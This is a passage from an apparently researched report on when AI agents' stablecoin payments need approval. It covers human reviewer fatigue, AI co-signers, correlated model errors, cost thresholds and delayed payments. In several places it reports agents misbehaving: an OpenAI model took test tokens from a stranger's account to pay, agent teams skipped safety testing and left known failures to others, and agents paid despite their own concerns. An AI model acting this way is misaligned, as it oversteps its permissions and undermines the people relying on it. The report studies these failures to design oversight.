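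Most of the data on human review comes from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate was 97% by August.

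A reviewer with a high approval rate could be catching almost any share of the bad payments. Suppose 3% of requests are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those and approves 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only 3% of the bad requests. If one request in a thousand is bad, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point avoided prompts by bypassing permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

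People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a sensible way to supervise code. It works less well for stablecoin payments, because interrupting the agent after a payment doesn't reverse it.

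*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. The study had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out.

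In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, which showed that people get worse at spotting rare signals during long periods of monitoring. It also cites later work on the "cry-wolf effect", in which repeated false alarms make people respond less to real ones.

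### Tests with planted requests

A direct way to measure detection is to plant bad requests and count how many the reviewer refuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this for human oversight generally, because a missed planted error is direct evidence of poor judgement.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid professional testers, the software replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

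Fatigue can't be the main explanation, since even the fresh testers missed about five in six. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The company also had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace human approval with an automated check as the default. The test is still evidence that people can approve plainly dangerous requests most of the time.

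Reviewers did better in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal, and participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). They readily noticed defects that made a check fail.

When participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases, so an owner can't learn much by asking the bookkeeper how sure they are. Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A false invoice with a familiar seller's name and a new account number resembles the hidden defects because nothing fails until the real seller asks for its money.

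Nobody appears to have measured how often people co-signing real payments proposed by agents catch the bad ones. The closest substitute is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and two of those were purchases, a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 of travel insurance.

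Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 11 approved the lounge pass and 12 approved the insurance. They refused 66% of these purchases overall, and wrongly refused about 6% of the actions the task required. The prompts were in plain language and gave the amounts, so unreadable data does not explain the misses. But no real money was at stake, and some participants may have thought travel insurance was a good idea. Approving an unneeded purchase is also a different kind of mistake from approving a $3,000 payment to a stranger's address.

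Putting these rates into the earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much depends on the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Bad requests missed | Chance of loss, if an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper, as assumed earlier | 10% | 1.0% |
| Yan's participants, two small purchases | 34% | 3.4% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, hidden defects | 61% | 6.1% |
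| Anthropic's testers, dangerous commands | 86% | 8.6% |

The research firm's bookkeeper would probably do better on an annual licence payment than a paid tester does on a fiftieth prompt, but a 90% catch rate is an optimistic assumption until somebody tests it. The table's figures are also for a single attempt. If the bookkeeper misses 34% of bad payments and the attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.66³, or 71%. A refusal for suspected fraud should therefore stop the agent until someone has found the cause.

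### Can a second AI co-sign?

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored and is available at any hour. Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* shows how to give one a signing key. Its example wallet has two agents and two humans as signers and requires two signatures. The first agent proposes and signs a payment, and the second collects it from the queue, signs it and executes it.

In place of a check, the sample code has only a comment that the second agent "could check this transaction". A developer who copied the code unchanged would have a wallet that requires two signatures but no review. Even with a good check, the two agents can pay without a human. Adding a third key, held by a human, and raising the threshold to three would prevent this.

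Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the model allowed 17% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. An AI payment reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "keep our subscriptions current" as permission for a $3,000 renewal.

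The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the material because it may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer performed worse when it received both. An AI co-signer should likewise work from the owner's request and the payment data. It also needs the firm's list of seller addresses, since the request alone may not show that an address is wrong.

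Models vary widely in how reliably they catch bad payments. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that make purchases, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks involving dishonest charges and GPT-6 Luna passed two. When sellers tried nine times to charge for the same data twice, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Repeat charges and prices above the seller's list price made up 112 of the 141 scam events in the benchmark. Ordinary code can catch both by checking receipts and price lists, so an owner doesn't have to rely on a model to catch them.

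Models can also notice a problem and pay anyway. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents against online fraud, agents that had raised a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes. Deceived agents that expressed concern usually said they went ahead because the user had asked them to, and sometimes treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. These agents were trying to finish a task, whereas a co-signer's only job is to check. Still, the software around an AI co-signer should withhold the signature and leave the decision to a person whenever the model raises a concern.

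### When reviewers miss the same payments

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad payments, and both must approve. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same payments, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, let q be each reviewer's miss rate and φ the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

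q² + φ·q(1 − q).

| Correlation between mistakes (φ) | Bad payments that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.24 | 7.8% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% |
| 1 | 20% |

The two middle values come from studies of language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 when nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Kohli converts this into independent votes with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation. The nine judges amount to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

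Using models from different companies makes their errors only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An owner who picks the two best models may therefore get more shared errors than expected.

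None of these studies involved payments. They also mostly concern judges who vote or answer questions, whereas a single co-signer can block a payment. Adding a second reviewer therefore still catches some additional bad payments, even if the two reviewers' mistakes are correlated, provided the first doesn't become less careful.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers must approve. In the firm's 2-of-3 wallet, the agent signs its own proposal, so either human can complete the payment alone. If the owner and bookkeeper both look at every bad payment and each independently misses 20%, at least one of them will approve 36% of bad payments (1 − 0.8²). Adding a second human therefore lets through more bad payments than the 20% a single reviewer would miss, unless the firm agrees that either person's refusal is final.

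#### An AI manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that an AI agent called Claudius ran in the company's offices. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into giving discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

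As with the coding prompts, that ratio alone doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, but the shop's other results suggest that many were. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale. Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, and another employee had to tell them that American law forbids such contracts.

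Anthropic attributes the shared blind spots to both agents running on the same underlying model. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the manager did. The models were from 2025 and current ones may be firmer, but using one model for both roles would still be a poor choice for a wallet. Anthropic also required Claudius to check with a human before making purchases.

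### Agents that leave the checking to others

Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated, and a reviewer may also check less carefully when somebody else shares the responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents couldn't meet both the safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and the cost goal, so they had to choose.

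Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the finished software on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84% of the gap.

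Review, the arrangement most like co-signing, did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each agent, having agents review one another, and having the project manager review everything. They also tried each version with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat gave mixed results.

The most effective approach was to name one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it, and to give the team written safety requirements. This closed the gap on the sepsis task and nearly closed it for four of the five models on a second task, recommending news articles, though the neglected checks explained less of the gap on that task. All the models were Claude models, and none of the tasks involved payments.

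The research firm could apply the same idea by making one co-signer responsible for the whole payment. That person or program would check the address against the firm's own records, match the amount to an order and confirm that someone wanted the purchase. A co-signer told only to "review the transaction" might check that the data is valid and assume the agent had checked the rest.

### Screening before a person looks

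The test with 1,053 testers provides the best argument for putting an AI check before the human one. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the humans approved, and the humans blocked six that it allowed, so both missed 110, or 10.4%. Adding the AI check to the human one would have reduced misses from 86.4% to 10.4%, while adding a human to the AI check would have reduced them only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

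Screening might also improve human review by reducing the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything until tiring after a fixed number of requests. When that number was 25, sending all 125 proposed actions to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. In the same model, if the system referred most routine requests to the reviewer, an attacker who sent one malicious request after 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time.

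Turan's simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show how quickly real people do. Yan's experiment found no benefit from fewer prompts over a short session. When a model approved some of the routine actions and cut the prompts from 18 to 10, participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% when they reviewed everything. A third group set their own rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked about spending. Those who were asked approved each of the two unrequested purchases 61% of the time. The case for AI screening therefore rests mainly on the bad requests it blocks itself.

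How strict the screen should be depends on the number of payments. In auto mode's early version, a fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At 400 data requests a day, the first stage alone would produce 34 false alarms, and the two stages together fewer than two. For the firm's five or so larger purchases a month, the first stage alone would produce about one false alarm every two or three months. The firm could use fixed rules for the two-cent requests and a strict AI check for everything that goes to the bookkeeper.

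Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. A person can call the licence seller or remember that the firm cancelled the product last month, which a model that sees only the request cannot do. The bookkeeper should make these checks before seeing the AI's verdict, since a "no problems found" label may discourage them from looking.

The firm can also plant tests, such as an occasional false invoice that pays an address it controls, so that no money is lost if the bookkeeper signs. The bookkeeper would have to pass 29 tests in a row for the firm to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, and at one test a month that would take more than two years. A few misses would reveal a weak reviewer much sooner. Testing may also improve the bookkeeper's reviewing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden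 defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

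## Above what amount should a payment need approval?

A careful review takes about as long for a $40 payment as for a $40,000 one, but the loss it can prevent grows with the amount. The approval threshold should therefore be the amount at which the loss a review is expected to prevent equals the cost of the reviewer's time.

### The break-even amount

Let A be the amount of a payment, p the probability that it is bad, d the reviewer's detection rate, L the share of a bad payment that the owner never gets back, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the owner expects to lose p·L·A on the payment. A reviewer who catches a share d of bad payments prevents p·d·L·A of that loss. The review pays when this is more than it costs, or when

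A > c / (p·d·L).

Suppose the research firm's bookkeeper needs three minutes to check a payment and costs the firm $40 an hour, so c is $2. The firm pays in stablecoins and expects to recover nothing from a thief, so L is 1.

| Payments that are bad (p) | Bad payments the reviewer catches (d) | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | $2,500 |
| 1% | 80% | $250 |
| 0.1% | 20% | $10,000 |

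In the first row, a thousand reviews cost $2,000 and catch 0.8 bad payments on average. Catching one bad payment therefore costs $2,500, so review is worthwhile only for payments above that amount. If the agent makes ten times as many bad payments, catching each one costs a tenth as much, and the threshold falls to $250.

The last row shows that a careless reviewer is a reason to ask for approval less often. A thousand reviews still cost $2,000 but catch only 0.2 bad payments, which works out to $10,000 for each one caught. Instead of lowering the threshold to make up for poor reviews, the firm would do better to improve the reviews or limit what the agent can spend.

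Banks face the same decision when they choose which transfers to investigate. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bank should act when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of acting divided by the amount. This is the formula above with d and L both equal to 1. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. The bank should investigate, even though the transfer is probably legitimate, because letting it through loses €100 on average.

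For the research firm, the $3,000 licence is just above the threshold in the first row. Reviewing a $40 dataset purchase saves money only if more than one in 16 such purchases is bad. Reviewing a two-cent data request would cost a hundred times the payment, so it would lose money even if every such request were bad.

#### Guessing the probability

If the estimate of p is off by a factor of ten, the formula's threshold will be too. If the firm reviews 300 of the agent's past payments in its ledger and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/300, or 1%. That supports a threshold of $250, but supporting one of $2,500 would take about 3,000 clean payments. Even a long clean record is little evidence about an attack that hasn't happened yet, so it makes sense to start with a low threshold and raise it slowly.

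The formula also counts ten losses of $300 as equal to one of $3,000. That is reasonable for sums the firm can absorb, but the firm should require approval for any payment it could not afford to lose, whatever the formula gives.

### What a review really costs

Besides three minutes of the bookkeeper's time, c includes the cost of wrongly refusing good payments. In Yan's experiment, people wrongly refused about 6% of the actions a task required. If each wrong refusal costs the firm $10 to sort out, that rate adds about 60 cents to every review and raises the threshold from $2,500 to $3,250.

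Waiting for approval can cost more than the review itself. Suppose the agent needs a dataset at midnight, the bookkeeper starts work at nine, and each idle hour costs the firm $1. The wait adds $9 to the $2 review, and with p at 1%, the break-even amount rises from $250 to $1,375. The licence renewal has no such delay cost because the firm knows the date months ahead, so the two purchases need different thresholds.

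Better software can remove much of the delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, suggests letting the agent pause a long task, notify a person by email or chat, and resume after approval. If the agent can work on another chapter of the report in the meantime, the wait barely delays the report.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the repeated failure of micropayments on the internet to the effort of judging whether each item was worth a few cents, which people found tiring even when payment systems became cheaper. The survey predicts that agents will succeed where people gave up, since an agent can judge each purchase quickly under a policy its owner sets once. Requiring the owner to approve every purchase would bring back the effort that people found tiring.

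### Why size is a useful way to sort payments

An approval threshold works best when a few payments account for most of the money, a pattern the Pareto distribution describes. If the smallest payment is $1 and the exponent is α, the share of payments larger than T dollars is T^(−α), and their share of the total value is T^(−(α − 1)). Payments are more uneven when α is lower.

With an exponent of 1.2, requiring approval above $10 sends 6.3% of payments to a person, and these make up 63% of the money spent. A $100 threshold sends only 0.4% of payments for approval, but these still make up 40% of the money. The average payment is $6, so 10,000 payments would total about $60,000, though the actual total would vary a lot because a few large payments account for much of it.

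The next table applies the formula to those 10,000 payments, with c at $2, d at 80% and L at 1. It assumes that 1% of payments of every size are bad, so $600 is at risk.

| Approval threshold | Payments reviewed | Share of value reviewed | Cost of reviews | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (review everything) | 10,000 | 100% | $20,000 | $480 | −$19,520 |
| $10 | 631 | 63% | $1,262 | $303 | −$959 |
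| $100 | 40 | 40% | $80 | $191 | $111 |
| $250 | 13 | 33% | $27 | $159 | $133 |
| $2,500 | about 1 | 21% | $2 | $100 | $99 |

A threshold of $250 gives the largest net gain, as the formula predicts. The owner loses far more by setting the threshold too low than too high. At $2,500, ten times the best amount, the net gain is still three quarters of the maximum. At $10, the reviews cost four times what they save.

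The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer stays equally careful however many requests arrive. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the bad payments among 40 requests, but tires and catches only 20% among 631, whatever the payment size. The higher threshold then prevents 32% of the possible loss (80% of 40%), and the lower one only 13% (20% of 63%), despite requiring nearly 16 times as many reviews. For the lower threshold to prevent more loss than the higher one, the reviewer would have to catch more than half of the bad payments.

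A careless review can still be worthwhile because it takes less time. A nine-second glance costs the firm 10 cents. If it catches 20% of bad payments and p is 0.1%, it breaks even on a $500 payment. Glancing at medium-sized payments could make sense, provided the bookkeeper still reads the large ones properly. Evidence that people get less careful as prompts pile up is mixed, but if both sizes are in one queue, the bookkeeper may start to skim the large payments too. The firm could put them in separate lists, or have an AI reviewer check the medium-sized ones.

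#### How uneven are real payments?

Stablecoin transfers as a whole are even more uneven than this example. *Scaling laws of Stablecoin Transactions* (Mukhia, Rai and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 370 million Ethereum transfers of USDC and USDT, the largest stablecoin. It reports exponents of about 1.6 under a convention that adds one to the exponent used here, so the comparable figure is about 0.6. With an exponent that low, the theoretical average payment is infinite, so the simple formula for the share of value doesn't work and the calculation needs a maximum payment. If payments ranged from $1 to $1 million with an exponent of 0.6, requiring approval above $100 would cover 6.3% of payments and 98% of the value.

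Those transfers include every use of the two coins. Agents' x402 payments are very different. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 432,913 payments through one x402 system on Base, worth $130,171 in all. Most of that value moved in circular transfers on a single day, and later payments were below one cent each. No sensible approval threshold would have stopped any of those later payments, or the average 32-cent payment in Ling and colleagues' much larger dataset.

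The research firm has both kinds of spending. In a year of 250 working days, its agent makes 100,000 data requests for $2,000. The licence costs another $3,000, and buying four datasets a month would add $1,920. With those purchases included, a $200 threshold would produce one approval request a year, covering 43% of the money, while a $20 threshold would produce 49 and cover 71%. Even the lower threshold would produce less than one approval request a week, so fatigue is hardly a concern and the choice depends on how likely a dataset purchase is to be bad.

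### What the amount leaves out

A thief who knows the threshold can avoid approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Only a cap on total spending over a given period would limit this.

A small payment can also be the start of a larger theft. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that systems that consider only the transaction value can miss the first frauds on a stolen card. Stopping a $5 fraud saves much more than $5 if the thief would have gone on to spend $2,000.

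Some dangerous requests move no money, such as raising the agent's weekly allowance or granting a token approval for $5,000 of USDC. An approval rule that covers only transfers above $200 would let both through.

The remedy is to compare the threshold with the exposure, which is the most the firm could lose by approving the request. For an ordinary payment, the exposure is the amount paid. For a token approval, it is the whole sum the approval permits, and for a higher allowance, it is the extra amount the agent could spend before somebody noticed. A first payment of $40 to a new seller has an exposure of only $40 if the approval covers just that payment. If the approval also adds the seller to the allowlist, the exposure includes whatever the agent could send the seller later.

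### A rule that uses risk as well as amount

Using exposure corrects the amount, but the probability also varies between payments. An invoice from the usual licence seller is far more suspicious with a new account number than with the old one. Let p and E be the probability and exposure for a particular request, w the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and f the cost of each wrong refusal. Here, c covers only the time and the delay.

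Without a review, the expected loss is p·L·E. With one, it is

c + p·(1 − d)·L·E + (1 − p)·w·f.

The second term is the loss from bad payments that the reviewer misses, and the third is the cost of refusing good ones. Reviewing is cheaper when

p·d·L·E > c + (1 − p)·w·f.

*FraudFox* (2026), which describes fraud screening for online orders, uses a similar comparison. It rejects the obvious score, price multiplied by the probability of fraud, because that score leaves out the cost of an investigation, the profit on a good order and the annoyance to an honest customer. A firm reviewing its agent's payments would count the interruption to the agent's work instead of customer annoyance.

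This example applies the rule to seven requests at the research firm and leaves out wrong refusals to keep the arithmetic simple. The probabilities are invented. As before, c is $2, d is 80% and L is 1.

| Request | Exposure | Chance it is bad | Loss a review would prevent | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data request to a known seller | $0.02 | 0.1% | less than $0.01 | No |
| Dataset from a known seller | $40 | 0.1% | $0.03 | No |
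| Dataset from a new seller, once only | $40 | 3% | $0.96 | No |
| Same purchase, with the seller added to the allowlist | $200 | 3% | $4.80 | Yes |
| Licence, usual account | $3,000 | 0.1% | $2.40 | Yes |
| Licence, changed account | $3,000 | 20% | $480 | Yes |
| Token approval | $5,000 | 1% | $40 | Yes |

Under a $200 threshold, both licence requests would be handled the same way. But the calculation supports a quick check of the first and a phone call to the seller for the second, since even a $20 call costs far less than the expected saving of $480.

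Few small firms will calculate a probability for every request, but they can get most of the benefit by setting separate thresholds for a few situations. With the figures above, the break-even amount is $2,500 for a known seller, about $83 for a new one and $12.50 when the account details have changed. A policy engine can recognise each situation from the firm's records.

#### Why the agent shouldn't estimate the risk

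It would be convenient to let the agent ask whenever it felt unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well language models make this choice. If the model acts wrongly, the owner bears an error cost, and if it asks, the owner bears a smaller labour cost. The model should ask when its chance of being right falls below

1 − (labour cost) / (error cost).

When an error costs four times as much as asking, the cut-off is a 75% chance of being right. This is equivalent to the bank's rule, which uses the chance of being wrong.

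Eight models were given decisions that depended on a prediction, such as whether a loan application would succeed or a hotel guest would cancel, and were told how accurate the prediction was likely to be. The accuracy at which a model asked half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%. A model with a threshold over 100% usually asked even when the prediction was almost certainly right. The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same developer, differed by 38 percentage points. The models were overconfident in two thirds of the comparisons.

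Instructions helped when the model also had time to reason. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more reasoning raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Training a small model to do the calculation step by step brought its share to nearly 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the model had to come up with the accuracy figure itself, as a payment agent would. All eight models are well behind current ones, and none of the tasks involved payments, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Even a better model may be quite sure that a payment is right when a fraudster has deceived it. An agent's doubts are therefore a useful extra reason to ask for approval, but it shouldn't skip a check because it is confident.

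*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has the agent ask for approval if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Applied literally to stablecoins, the irreversibility condition would require approval for all 400 of the firm's daily data requests, because none of them can be reversed. In the formula above, irreversibility increases L by making a bad payment more expensive, but the loss on a two-cent request is still only two cents.

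### Between paying and asking

A wallet can pay immediately or wait for permission. It can also pay and notify the owner, or announce the payment and make it after a delay unless somebody cancels.

| Response | Research firm's use | What happens if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | Two-cent data requests | The payment has already gone |
| Pay and notify | $40 dataset from a known seller | The payment has already gone, and so may the next one |
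| Delay with a right to cancel | Licence renewal at the usual price, to the usual account | The wallet pays when the delay ends |
| Wait for approval | New or changed account, token approval, higher limit | The wallet refuses |

Notifying the owner after a payment is most useful for card payments, which the owner may still be able to dispute. With a stablecoin, a notice can only help prevent a second bad payment, so it suits purchases where the owner can afford one loss but not several.

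Cobo holds any transfer above a review threshold until the owner approves it, and refuses outright any transfer above a higher hard cap. The research firm might set these limits at $200 and $5,000, so that the bookkeeper could approve the licence but could not be tricked into approving a payment of $50,000. Cobo fixes both limits when the agent's permission becomes active, so nobody can raise the cap mid-task.

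A limit's effect also depends on how the wallet combines it with others. Cobo applies every limit, but Wang's design allows a payment if any active policy permits it, so a new $50 limit has no effect while an older $500 one is still active. Wang's design also has an option to review an agent's first payment under each policy. It doesn't cover later payments, so only an allowlist will catch one that goes to a stranger.

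Wang's target is to block or refer no more than 5% of legitimate requests. For an agent making 400 legitimate requests a day, that would still allow 20 needless interruptions daily, so a target for false alarms should limit the number per week as well as the percentage.

### When a delay is better than prior approval

A cancellable delay and prior approval give the same protection if the bookkeeper looks at the payment in time. If nobody looks, requiring prior approval blocks a good payment, whereas a delay lets a bad one through.

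Let F be the cost to the firm when a good payment fails. If nobody looks, the delay is the better arrangement when

p·L·A < (1 − p)·F.

Suppose the licence expires on Friday, the bookkeeper is ill, and a lapse would cost the firm $500 in lost work. For the usual account, with p at 0.1%, paying without an answer loses $3 on average and refusing loses almost $500, so the wallet should pay. If the account number has changed and p is 20%, paying loses $600 on average and refusing loses $400, so the wallet should refuse. The two expected losses are equal when p is about 14%.

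An attacker can make the owner more likely than usual to miss a payment request by sending it on a Friday evening or burying it among dozens of harmless notices. Wang gives the example of 50 review requests in 30 minutes, after which a person may start approving without reading, and the design does not yet limit the rate. A cancellable delay is even easier to exploit, because the owner only has to overlook one notice for the payment to go through. The wallet should therefore allow only a few delayed payments at a time and require prior approval if more arrive.

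The delay has to be long enough for somebody to see the notice during normal work. Twenty-four hours covers a night but not a weekend, so one full working day is a better minimum for the research firm. The bookkeeper should be able to release a payment early, and either the bookkeeper or the owner should be able to cancel it without the other's agreement. The wallet must not sign until the delay ends, because if the agent gives the seller a signed payment at the start, the seller may be able to collect before anyone can object.

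Delays work best for predictable bills. They don't work for purchases the agent needs immediately or for prices that expire within minutes. Rule changes and token approvals should never take effect just because nobody objected, since one missed notice could put far more at risk than a single payment.

### What should happen if nobody answers a request?

If a payment needs approval and nobody responds, it has to be rejected. Otherwise an attacker only needs to wait until the approver is asleep. In Wang's design, an unanswered request expires after 30 minutes by default, and the agent is notified that the request failed. The owner can also approve a request with changes, such as a lower amount.

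Thirty minutes is short for a small firm. A bookkeeper at lunch would miss the request, and a request sent in the evening would always fail. A limit of one working day would suit the licence better, with a reminder to the bookkeeper after two hours and a copy to the owner after four. If the request expires, the agent should receive a notice that distinguishes this from a refusal. It can then ask again in the morning, but the wallet should limit repeats so that an attacker cannot keep asking until someone gives in.

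The agent also needs a safe way to continue without the purchase. If the dataset is unavailable, it might finish the report from other sources and note what is missing. It should not look for another way to pay, as the OpenAI model did when it took test tokens from a stranger's account.

### Every purchase, above a limit, or never

OpenAI currently asks the user to approve every purchase. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for some ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* says that OpenAI's shopping agents, called dots, show the user the merchant, items, total and card before paying. The user then confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after the user confirms, according to Help Net Security's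 *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares the check to the one in Meta's Muse.

For household shopping, an approval threshold of zero is easy to defend. A confirmation that takes 15 seconds costs 10 cents if the user values their time at $24 an hour. Suppose 5% of proposed purchases are not what the user wanted, the user notices 80% of these when asked to confirm, and refunds recover half the money spent on the rest. The break-even amount is then 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5), or $5, and most online orders cost more than that. The agents are also new, so nobody has a reliable estimate yet of how often they propose unwanted purchases.

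The same policy would not work for an agent that buys data by the request, and OpenAI doesn't intend to keep it for every purchase. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate some purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product categories and time periods. The first release does not include these controls. The plan goes back at least to June, when Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements set by users. Visa and OpenAI also had in mind business invoices and coding agents that buy computing power, where asking about each purchase would soon become impractical.

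Wallet companies such as Cobo and Fireblocks instead let agents pay without approval up to a limit. Their customers include businesses whose agents make many similar payments, and approving each one would take a lot of staff time. But a badly chosen limit does more damage with stablecoins than with a card.

Nik Pash, who built Lobstar Wilde, advises against giving agents guardrails or telling them what not to do, according to ITC.ua. To make agents seem less soulless, he recommends concentrating on their personality and letting them have fun. This may be good advice for an agent whose purpose is entertainment. After the accident, Lobstar Wilde continued to hand out about $500 of tokens at a time to people who completed tasks.

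An approval threshold in the wallet wouldn't interfere with any of that. It adds nothing to the agent's instructions. The $1,000 threshold would have stopped the accidental transfer and let every $500 gift through. Even if the transfer is valued at the $40,000 or so that the recipient raised, and such a transfer had only a one in a thousand chance of being a mistake, a $2 review would have prevented an expected loss of $32.

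## What have size thresholds done in existing payment and purchasing systems?

Organisations have long let employees make small purchases without approval, and economists and auditors have measured the results. In 1994 a US law let federal employees buy anything costing up to $2,500 without competing bids, provided they judged the price reasonable. The limit rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. Employees mostly make these "micro-purchases" with government payment cards. *Acquisition Reform* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites an early study in which buying small items by card often cut purchasing costs by more than half.

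### When approvals raise prices

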